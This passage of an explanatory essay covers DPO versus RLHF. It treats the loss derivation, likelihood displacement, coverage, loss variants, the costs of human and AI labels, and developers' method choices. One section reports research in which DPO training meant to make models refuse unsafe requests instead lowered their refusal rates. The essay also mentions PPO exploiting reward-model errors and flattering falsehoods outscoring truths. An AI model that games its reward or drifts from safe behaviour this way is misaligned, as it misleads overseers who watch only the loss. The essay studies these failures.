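The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.103. The best answer's score of 0.2 is 0.097 plus 0.103, and the worst answer's score of 0 is −0.103 plus 0.103. The difference is 0.2 with or without this term. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that dropping it changes neither the predicted preferences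 nor the best model, since every answer's score shifts by the same amount.

The last step replaces the unknown best model with $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, and adjusts it to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

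This is the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, except that $\beta$ times the log ratio replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this product the implicit reward.

The loss for each pair uses four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the model in training and one for each answer under the reference copy. The model generates no text during training. The reference copy never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* that this cuts peak memory by about half.

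Each update raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, with a weight that depends on how wrong the model still is about the pair. At the start, the two answers have equal implicit rewards and the weight is 0.5. Once the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 1, the weight falls to 0.27. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

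$\beta$ sets how far the model has to move. The implicit rewards must differ by 1 for the model to predict the judge's choice with 73% probability. This requires the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one to grow about 22,000-fold when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 7.4-fold when $\beta$ is 0.5.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best model only under certain assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a single score per answer. The reference copy must give every answer some probability, and $\beta$ must be above zero. The language model must be able to represent $\pi^*$, and RLHF's reward model the true scores. Training must also get the scores right for every answer, including those that never appear in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalence "folklore"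 because learning from a finite sample can at best make the scores accurate on average for the kind of answers in the sample.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out how RLHF and DPO compare when data is unlimited but the models are not. If the reward model can represent the true scores but the language model can't represent $\pi^*$, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. RLHF learns the true scores and then looks for the language model that scores best among those it can represent, while DPO looks for the one whose log ratios best match the preferences, which may be a different model. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are limited, either method can do better.

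When the language model is limited, DPO can make it worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers in which DPO lowers the average true reward below that of the starting model, although RLHF would have raised it. The outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data, so whoever assembles the dataset can change the result without changing any labels. In this example, DPO learns what it should if comparisons between the first two answers greatly outnumber the others.

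This may matter in practice even though large language models are very flexible. Shi and colleagues point out that developers with little computing power often restrict what training can change, and DPO appeals most to those developers.

DPO can also need more data than training a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features of an answer affect its true score. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a separate reward model can reduce it to roughly $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the difference is about a hundredfold, ignoring constants. But the reward model's advantage depends on a learning method designed to look for a few important features, and the task is much simpler than judging text.

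### How a chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the chosen and rejected answers start with log-probabilities of −50 and −48. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference copy, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$.

After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability is −52 and the rejected one's is −60. The log ratios are now −2 and −12, so the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.2. The chosen answer's reward is 1.0 higher, and the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(1.0)=0.313$. The loss fell even though the chosen answer became about seven times less likely, because the rejected answer became about 160,000 times less likely.

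The loss would also be 0.313 if the chosen answer had risen to −40 and the rejected one had stayed at −48. The DPO loss is the same for both models, although one has become much more likely to write the answer the judge preferred and the other has become less likely to write it.

Training can reduce the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, other answers must become more likely. This is harmless if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse, for instance if they mean the opposite.

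They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

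This happens because a language model stores each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. Training on a pair of one-word responses pushes the model in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, which also makes other words more likely if their vectors point in that direction.

In a simplified example, each word is a vector of two numbers, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). Multiplying each word's vector by (1, 1) number by number and adding the results shows how hard the update pushes that word, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as the training requires, but "Yes" gains just as much on "No" because the subtraction has removed the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

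For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two answers look to the model. Let $h_c$ be the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes at each token of the chosen answer, and $h_r$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$h_c\cdot h_r-\|h_c\|^2$$

and higher values predict more displacement. They tested this on UltraFeedback, using subsets of 512 pairs and three models. The ranking by this score matched the ranking by displacement every time, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it. On pairs with low scores, the chosen answers became more likely, as one would hope.

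### When training to refuse produced fewer refusals

The most important finding for safety comes from an attempt to make two models refuse more often. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

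On the training prompts, DPO reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training data rewarded only refusal, with no competing goal of helpfulness. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A developer who watched only the loss would have thought the training was working.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contained two similar answers, like "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answers to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

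The fall in refusal rates seems to have come from the similarity of the paired answers rather than from the AI labels. When the researchers chose at random which of two similar answers to label as better, instead of using the reward model, the results were much the same. A careful human choosing between two nearly identical refusals would probably have run into the same trouble. Refusal rates did not fall when the researchers used a separate set of answers labeled by human raters, but those answers came from a wide range of models, so the pairs differed as well as the labeler.

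Displacement must often be harmless, though, since DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, as Razin and colleagues note. Song and colleagues argue that it can even be desirable. If both answers in a pair are mediocre, a model should learn to write something better than either, which means making both less likely. Geng and colleagues saw this kind of extrapolation when a preference for three headings over two led a model to write 81. A pair contains no information about whether going further in the same direction will improve the answers.

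### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Standard DPO learns from pairs that someone collected before training began. Song and colleagues analyze the consequences in terms of coverage, which measures how well the data represent the answers that a model might go on to write. They assume that the pairs come from the reference copy. Global coverage then means that there is a number $C$ such that, for every possible model $\pi$, every prompt and every answer,

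$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

In practice, global coverage requires the reference copy to have a reasonable chance of writing anything that any model might write. Local coverage requires this only for text that models that haven't drifted far from the reference copy might write. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it approaches the best model, but that local coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits.

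Suppose the data only compares answers A and B, and people like them equally. The reference copy writes each half the time and never writes a third answer, C. The best model also splits its answers evenly between A and B. But a model that writes A and B 5% of the time each, and C 90% of the time, fits the comparisons just as well, because A and B have become less likely by the same factor. Song and colleagues show that C can gain probability even if the implicit rewards of A and B must each be nearly right. With $\beta$ at 0.1, C gets 9.5% of the probability if both rewards are too low by 0.01.

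RLHF prevents this by penalizing drift on the answers that the model currently writes. In this example, the penalty becomes infinite as soon as the model writes C, because the reference copy never writes C. Real language models give every string of words at least a tiny probability, so the penalty would be large but finite. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the drift of the best model under RLHF can't exceed $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit, because it compares the model with the reference copy only on the answers in the dataset.

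The proof that global coverage is sufficient for DPO assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* drops that assumption, and in its three-answer example DPO fails despite full coverage. RLHF's guarantee is also limited, because a model with little average drift can still make a few rare answers far more likely.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a drift penalty, measured on fresh answers, to the DPO loss. Their method, HyPO, needs no new labels because the penalty depends only on the probabilities of the answers. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, average drift fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary rose from 44% to 51%. But HyPO brings back one of the slow parts of PPO, because the model has to write answers during training.

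Measuring drift on fresh answers still gives the model no information about which of them are good. In online versions of DPO, the current model writes new pairs of answers during training, and these are then labeled. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that one version brings back a reward model to do the labeling.

### What the variants change

Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss, usually to correct one weakness or save more memory. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. If the data always mark the same answer as better, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, so training has no natural stopping point. IPO sets a target for that gap and penalizes the squared distance from it. In the version Lambert gives, the target is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the worked example the gap went from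 0 to 10, so the IPO loss would be the same for the trained model as for the untrained one. Like DPO, though, IPO controls only the gap, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labeled good or bad, so it needs no second answer to compare, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Its loss function treats good and bad answers asymmetrically, following the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Using single labels could make human feedback cheaper to collect, since a user who clicks a thumbs-up button has already supplied one.

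Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO) both drop the reference copy. ORPO combines preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning in one stage. One part of its loss raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the other compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers, where an answer with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$.

SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin. If the chosen answer in the worked example has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 40, their averages after training are −2.6 and −1.5, so SimPO would still count the pair as wrongly ordered. Dividing by length is meant to counter a bias toward long answers. SimPO also has no reference copy, so its loss does not measure how far the model has moved from its starting point.

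Lambert thinks the choice among these variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. None of them depends on whether a person or a machine did the labeling.

### What DPO does to human grounding

DPO can also use preference labels from either people or a model. Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons for summaries and chat answers, but for film reviews they had a sentiment classifier pick the more positive text. The loss was the same in all three cases. Lambert writes that these algorithms need feedback data, "not necessarily human feedback data". Switching from PPO to DPO therefore doesn't by itself remove people from the labeling.

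DPO can still make AI labels more attractive indirectly. In RLHF, people label one batch of answers, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores as many new answers as training requires. With DPO, every answer the model learns from needs its own label. A developer who wants fresh pairs every few hours would struggle to get them labeled by contractors in time, so the obvious choices are an LLM judge or a reward model.

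Developers could also examine the separate reward model before training the language model against it. They could test it on human comparisons it hadn't seen, as OpenAI did with labelers whose choices were not in the training data. They could also write a flattering falsehood and a blunt truth, check which scored higher, and fix the labels if the falsehood did. These tests can miss faults because a reward model is a neural network that gives scores without explanations, but they take little work and don't require access to the finished assistant.

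After DPO, anyone with the trained model and the reference copy can still compute the implicit reward of any answer. The standard code already calculates it for each training pair, and a negative value for a chosen answer means that the answer has become less likely. A developer can use these values to watch for displacement with almost no extra computation. However, the implicit reward forms along with the model's behavior, so no one can check it before it has had any effect.

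The implicit reward model also seems to score new answers less accurately. In tests on models with two to seven billion parameters, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that it consistently did worse than a separately trained reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two kinds using the same data, loss and underlying language model, so that they differed only in how they computed the reward. The implicit kind relied more on superficial cues from particular tokens. This is a concern for human grounding because people usually prefer an answer for its meaning, and a model that has learned the wording instead may not apply the preference to a paraphrase.

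But there is a good argument for removing the reward model. It is an imperfect stand-in for the people who made the comparisons, and PPO exploits its mistakes. Raheja and Pochhi describe RLHF as making two approximations. It turns comparisons into scores, and it relies on a reward model to score answers unlike those in its training data. DPO removes only the second approximation. Shi and colleagues' analysis supports removing the reward model when it is the limiting factor, because fitting one can lose information that the labels contain. They cite InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest language model.

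I find this convincing for what DPO learns about the answers in its dataset, but less so for the answers it will write later.

A model trained with DPO also has to generalize from its pairs to new text, so the risk of generalizing badly shifts from a separate reward model to the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalize compared with an explicit reward, and whether it would have its own form of overoptimization. Training directly on labels is therefore easiest to justify when the pairs are plentiful, clearly different from each other and similar to what the model writes.

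A developer using DPO can still inspect what a model learns from the preference labels by training a separate reward model on the same pairs. Because this reward model is used only for inspection and not to train the language model, it requires one extra training run but not the sampling and critic that make PPO awkward.

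## What human labels, AI labels and training runs cost

DPO needs a label for every answer it trains on, so its cost depends heavily on the price of a label. Published prices range from about a tenth of a cent to more than $10. Much of that range comes from differences in the length of the texts, whether crowdworkers or lawyers label them, and how many opinions are collected for each label.

### The six-cent AI label

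Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, set out their arithmetic in full. They priced one judgment about which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. At the time, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens that GPT-4 read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens that it wrote. The instructions, post and summaries averaged 830 tokens, and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. Because language models can favor an answer for its position, the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. The cost in dollars is

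$$2\times\frac{830\times 0.03+61\times 0.06}{1000}=0.057$$

which they rounded to $0.06.

The $0.06 estimate assumes that the judge reads the prompt once for each order, but in the researchers' method it reads the prompt twice. After the judge writes its reasoning, the researchers feed the prompt and the reasoning back in and use the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the label. The second reading adds about 891 tokens each time, which would raise the price to $0.11. A developer who runs the judge on its own machines can store the first reading and avoid most of the extra cost, so $0.06 is best taken as the price of an efficient set-up. Nobody paid this price in the experiments, because the labels came from Google's own PaLM 2 models.

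The estimate for a human label uses Google Cloud's price for classifying text, which was $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. A post with two summaries averages 304 words, so a label costs $0.67 at the midpoint and $0.55 to $0.78 across the range. This could be too low, because classifying a text may well be quicker than comparing two.

Lee and colleagues concluded that AI labeling is over ten times cheaper than human labeling, but they didn't count the AI judge's second reading, which lowers the ratio from 11 to about 6. They also left out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge.

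An AI label also costs more when a developer asks the model for more judgments. Lee and colleagues tried averaging 16 judgments for each order of the two responses, which would have cost $0.91 per label at GPT-4's prices, more than a human label cost. Agreement with human choices fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%.

### Pricing a human comparison by the hour

Reading time explains much of the variation in the price of human labels. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed annotators as they read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average, after the researchers removed outliers to exclude breaks.

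*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying people £9 an hour, about $12, to label TikTok comments for hate speech. It puts the cost at $0.083 per label, which implies about 25 seconds per comment. At the same wage, a 419-second comparison costs $1.40, or 17 times as much, because the task takes longer.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar figure from an earlier project's total payments to crowdworkers. That project paid at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 samples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each. The paper uses the lower figure, which covers only pay.

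*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, reports a combined cost of ¥6.3 per pair for three annotators, or about $0.90 at seven yuan to the dollar. It also reports that labeling a prompt with nine answers costs about ¥150, but nine answers make 36 pairs, which would cost ¥227 at ¥6.3 each. AI labels from GPT-3.5 cost ¥0.32 per prompt, so human labels cost either 470 or 710 times as much, depending on which figure is right.

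Experts cost far more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers made 1,530 comparisons of legal work and scored 1,539 pieces against rubrics. The paper values the lawyers' time at about $48,500, using rates of $125 an hour for some and $1,000 for others, though many worked for free. Comparing took less than half as long as scoring, so each comparison was worth at most $10.50 if both tasks had the same mix of lawyers.

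Lambert gives the broadest range, estimating that as of 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and an AI judgment costs less than $0.01. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the calculations above support his range for human comparisons that take several minutes or need an expert.

### Getting more pairs from the same reading

If most of the cost is reading time, a developer can save money by asking people who have read the answers for more than just a choice between them. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators choose the better answer, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone.

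An eight-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite formed a new pair with the version before it. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so two answers could yield 9.4 pairs plus the original comparison. That is 1.4 pairs per minute of human work, compared with 0.14 for ordinary comparisons. At £9 an hour, the labor cost falls from $1.40 to $0.15 per pair.

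CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may teach a model more than others. Their results suggest that the kind of pair mattered more than the number. In human evaluations, a model trained on 277 ordinary comparisons had an Elo rating of 1465, while one trained on 277 rewrite steps had 1620. Training on all 1,303 rewrite steps raised the rating only to 1634. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that rating would beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time.

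The test used only 40 prompts and 263 human comparisons, and the two methods used different training losses. When the researchers trained on the rewrite steps with DPO, the model could degenerate badly, which fits the finding that DPO works poorly on pairs of similar answers.

Marking passages ties the data more closely to human judgment in one respect, because people say what is wrong with an answer instead of only rejecting it. However, the method depends on the unchecked assumption that each rewrite is an improvement. A developer who wants people to confirm this would have to pay them to read more.

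### The price of 60,000 comparisons

The table shows what 60,000 comparisons would cost at each price, with yuan converted at seven to the dollar. That is about one comparison for each prompt in UltraFeedback.

| Estimate | Per comparison | 60,000 comparisons | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Yang and colleagues | up to $10.50 | up to $630,000 | Assumed value of lawyers' time |
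| Human, Lambert | $1 to over $10 | $60,000 to over $600,000 | Rough range for 2026 |
| Human, CH-Wang and colleagues | $1.40 | $84,000 | 419 seconds at £9 an hour |
| Human, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $78,000 | Crowdworkers' pay |
| Human, Li and colleagues | $0.90 | $54,000 | Three annotators per pair |
| Human, Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $40,200 | List price for short texts |
| Human marks with AI rewrites, CH-Wang and colleagues | $0.15 | $8,750 | Annotators' pay at £9 an hour |
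| AI, Lee and colleagues | $0.06 to $0.11 | $3,600 to $6,600 | GPT-4 at 2023 prices |
| AI, Banerjee and colleagues | $0.0102 to $0.0194 | $612 to $1,164 | Writing the prompts and answers, plus 32 judgments per pair |
| AI, Lambert | under $0.01 | under $600 | One judgment |
| AI, Li and colleagues | $0.0013 | $76 | GPT-3.5, both orders |

Banerjee and colleagues give the most complete AI price, because it includes the prompts and answers as well as the labels. It is still about 130 times lower than their human price for the helpfulness data. In their experiment, synthetic pairs were better value on small budgets.

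The savings matter most to small developers, and Lambert says cheap AI feedback opened this research to people who had been priced out. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford $84,000, so the price of a single set of ordinary labels is a weak explanation for switching to AI feedback. Cost explains more if the company needs expert labelers or has to buy new labels every time the model or the instructions change.

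### Costs outside the price of a label

Human data usually comes through a vendor. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, although he calls this a smaller contract in his book. The vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. Buyer and vendor use the early batches to refine the instructions, and the buyer discards much of that data. If two of six equal batches are discarded, each remaining comparison costs 50% more. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on human data that never reached a final model.

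Developers who can pay for human labels may still struggle to get them, because vendors have a limited supply of workers and favor large budgets and famous customers. Developers have to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead, and they can't easily postpone if the model isn't ready. They also need a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives. Without one, they can't tell the vendor what to change, and the data may be stale by the time they can. Contracts often forbid publishing the data, which is a serious drawback for anyone building an open model.

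Paying for rejected work can more than double the price of human labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, which was less than crowdworkers once rejected work was included.

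Human labels also take time to collect. At 419 seconds each, 60,000 comparisons take almost 7,000 hours. A team the size of OpenAI's 40 contractors would need more than four weeks of full-time work, not counting recruitment and training. OpenAI also screened its contractors on how they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. An AI judge removes the need to recruit, train and screen contractors, and it can work through many comparisons at once.

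AI labels also require someone to design the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI judges nearly the same written guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight worked examples, and let some of the models search the web. Longer prompts cost more. Lee and colleagues calculated that 87% of the cost was for text the judge read, so adding eight full examples could multiply the total several times. They also compared instructions using 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task that people had already labeled. Those labels came free from public datasets, but a developer working on a new task would have to pay for such labels.

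Having people check an AI judge's labels can cost more than producing them. Li and colleagues had people review 500 AI-labeled pairs from each main category of prompt and reported results for four categories. If that means 2,000 pairs at ¥6.3 each, the check cost ¥12,600. Labeling all 18,500 prompts with their improved AI judge, at ¥0.35 per prompt, cost about ¥6,500.

Paying people to check a sample of the AI labels was well worth the cost. The basic judge agreed with people on only 58.6% of pairs, while the improved version, which cost 9% more, agreed on 68.4%. Human labels for the same prompts would have cost at least ¥2.8 million. Using AI labels and paying for the human check saved over 99% of that, so cost is a poor reason to skip the check, even where it justifies using AI labels.

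### What training costs, and what DPO saves

Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the PPO stage took 60, about 12 times as much. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that these figures exclude the cost of human labels.

If a chip performs 100 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, both round numbers chosen for illustration, the PPO run takes 14,400 chip-hours and costs roughly $29,000. At Lambert's $1 to $10 a prompt, human rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts would cost $33,000 to $330,000, so AI labels could save more money than DPO on a single run.

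Developers rarely do just one run, however. Lambert estimates that finding a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the last few training runs. The Tülu 3 team first ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models. Repeating the PPO run 10 times would cost $290,000 in this example, but the same labels could be reused each time. DPO therefore saves the most for developers who are still experimenting.

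If PPO's four models are the same size, PPO needs 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token as DPO. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate that training on one token takes six operations per parameter. Reading or writing a token without training takes about two. In PPO, writing the answer takes two operations per parameter, evaluating it with the other three models takes six, and training the actor and the critic takes 12, for a total of 20. DPO takes six to train the model and two to run the reference copy, for a total of eight. If the reward model and critic are very small, the PPO total falls to about 10 and most of the difference disappears.

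The savings in memory and time are larger. DPO keeps two models in memory instead of four, or only one if the developer stores the reference model's probabilities. With one model, it shouldn't need much more memory than supervised fine-tuning, although it has to process two answers per prompt. Santacroce and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning's memory use at less than a third of PPO's. DPO also skips the sampling that takes up much of PPO's running time, but a developer who needs fresh pairs from the current model still has to sample them.

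Lambert cites run times reported by the developers of Olmo 3, a recent open model with 32 billion parameters. They tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. A full set of DPO trials took about 18 hours, with 64 chips per job, but hardware problems spread the work over several days. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days. The developers later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 chips, or roughly 113,000 chip-hours.

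The team's reinforcement learning used tasks with checkable answers, so this isn't a direct comparison of PPO with DPO. But it shows that a team using DPO for preferences may be willing to pay for reinforcement learning elsewhere, so by then expense alone can't explain why such a team chose DPO.

### Is the gap between human and AI prices widening?

AI labels for routine comparisons have almost certainly become cheaper. At the GPT-4 prices Lee and colleagues used, judging one pair of summaries cost about $0.029. Banerjee and colleagues spent $0.0194 per summary pair, which covered writing the text and both summaries and collecting 32 judgments from Qwen3-32B, an open model. Each judgment therefore cost at most about $0.0006, a fall of more than 45-fold in about three years. The judges and prompts differ, so the comparison shows that the cost fell but not precisely how fast. Lambert says human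 labor costs have stayed roughly constant while models have become better and cheaper for a given level of performance.

The price a developer pays for an AI judgment can differ from the cost of producing it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* argues that researchers tend to treat the price of using a commercial model as the cost of annotation. It notes that running models on a university's own cluster would have cost more than the paper's authors spent. Commercial prices could rise if providers now charge less than their costs.

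The trend is less clear for difficult comparisons. Lambert's example of a judge costing less than $0.01 is GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer judge that searches the web and reasons at length uses far more tokens per label, which offsets some of the fall in price per token. People may also still label the hard cases, as Lambert cites research in favor of sending challenging examples to human labelers and most of the rest to an AI judge. Part of the widening gap may therefore come from comparing cheap AI labels on easy questions with expensive human labels on hard ones, where a developer still needs experts to check the AI judge.

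## What the training reports of released models show about method choice

Many developers publish training reports, which we can use to test whether cost drove their choice of methods. If it did, groups with small budgets should have switched first and gone furthest, rich developers should have kept expensive methods that work better, and everyone should have changed course when prices or tools changed. The events of 2023 fit these expectations well. Later choices fit less well, because some rich developers gave up things they could easily afford and kept paying for others that had cheap substitutes.

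### Small groups moved first

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and that most supposedly aligned models had received only supervised fine-tuning. That summer Meta released Llama 2, which it had tuned with human comparisons and PPO. The first well-known DPO models, Zephyr from Hugging Face and Tülu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, followed in the autumn. Both were trained on AI labels.

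The groups with less money were the first to adopt AI labels and DPO, and they adopted the two together. Most open models had previously had no preference tuning, so these groups weren't replacing human labelers.

DPO spread only after developers could download a suitable dataset and copy settings that worked. Lambert says it took people until about the fall to find these. The algorithm needed as little computation in May as in November, so price doesn't explain the delay. UltraFeedback came out during those months, and Lambert credits it with helping to start the DPO era.

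### Meta dropped PPO but kept its annotators

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3, released in 2024, although it could have paid for PPO. It trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, and the largest version had 405 billion parameters. Its researchers tried PPO and similar algorithms but reported that DPO took less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval.

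Human annotators still supplied the labels. They talked with the models and compared two answers at each turn, each from a different model. They marked how strongly they preferred the better one, on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They could then improve it by editing it or telling the model what to fix. The improved answer ranked above both originals, so one prompt could yield a ranking of three answers. Meta discarded pairs that annotators found close. It repeated this process for six rounds, with harder prompts as the models improved. For DPO, it mainly used the newest comparisons so that the pairs resembled what the current model would write.

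Meta probably didn't choose DPO only to save money, because it kept its human annotators, and replacing them with AI labels can save more than DPO does on a single training run. It also kept a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning. Meta had to modify DPO as well, adding a supervised term to the loss with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied.

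Meta relied less on human writing, and models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data. Lambert says synthetic data has largely replaced human writing for fine-tuning examples because a strong model's answers are better than those of most human writers. For preference data, he calls the picture mixed. Price alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since both kinds of human work are expensive. A likelier explanation is that developers replaced people where models did the job better and kept them where that was less certain.

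### Preference pairs without a preference

For Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, GPT-4o labelled answers from a pool of models that included the one in training. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, released in July 2025, without reinforcement learning. It was an early open model to use DPO on reasoning traces, the long passages in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's next family of models, gives the fullest account of why a developer would use DPO on reasoning traces. Most developers of reasoning models had left out preference tuning because earlier work treated it mainly as a way to match human values. The Olmo team used it to improve reasoning. For each of 200,000 prompts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. This method, called delta learning,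 labels the answers without anyone comparing them.

The team had a good reason to use DPO that was unrelated to cost. Its model had already been trained to imitate so many reasoning traces that more imitation made it worse. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger Qwen model's answers lowered a seven-billion-parameter version's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Training with DPO on the same answers paired with much worse ones raised it to 72.9.

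The team also explains that it didn't use an AI judge for these pairs because a judge needs answers from many different models to find useful contrasts, and few open models showed their reasoning. Cost had more influence on the choice of prompts. Experiments on long traces were expensive, so the team tested prompt mixtures on ordinary short answers and reused the best ones for reasoning.

The Olmo 3 team added pairs labeled by GPT-4.1 when training the version that answers without a reasoning trace. At first, replacing GPT-4o with this newer judge and updating the pool of models that wrote the answers produced worse results than the old dataset. The developers suspect that nearly all the new answers were good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected ones. They solved the problem by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer to each prompt as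 the rejected one.

People still had some influence on the Olmo pairs. About a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning version came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the developers chose between finished versions partly by reading their answers. Because borrowed text can carry someone else's standards, they also removed supervised fine-tuning examples with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values in the reasoning. Such filters catch only what developers think to look for, and they don't show whether people would prefer the chosen answers.

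### Why developers returned to online reinforcement learning

If DPO had simply been a cheaper way to do the same job, a nonprofit like the Allen Institute would have had little reason to add reinforcement learning. Yet the Olmo team did so at great expense, using a method based on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, each gets a score, and training compares each score with the group's average:

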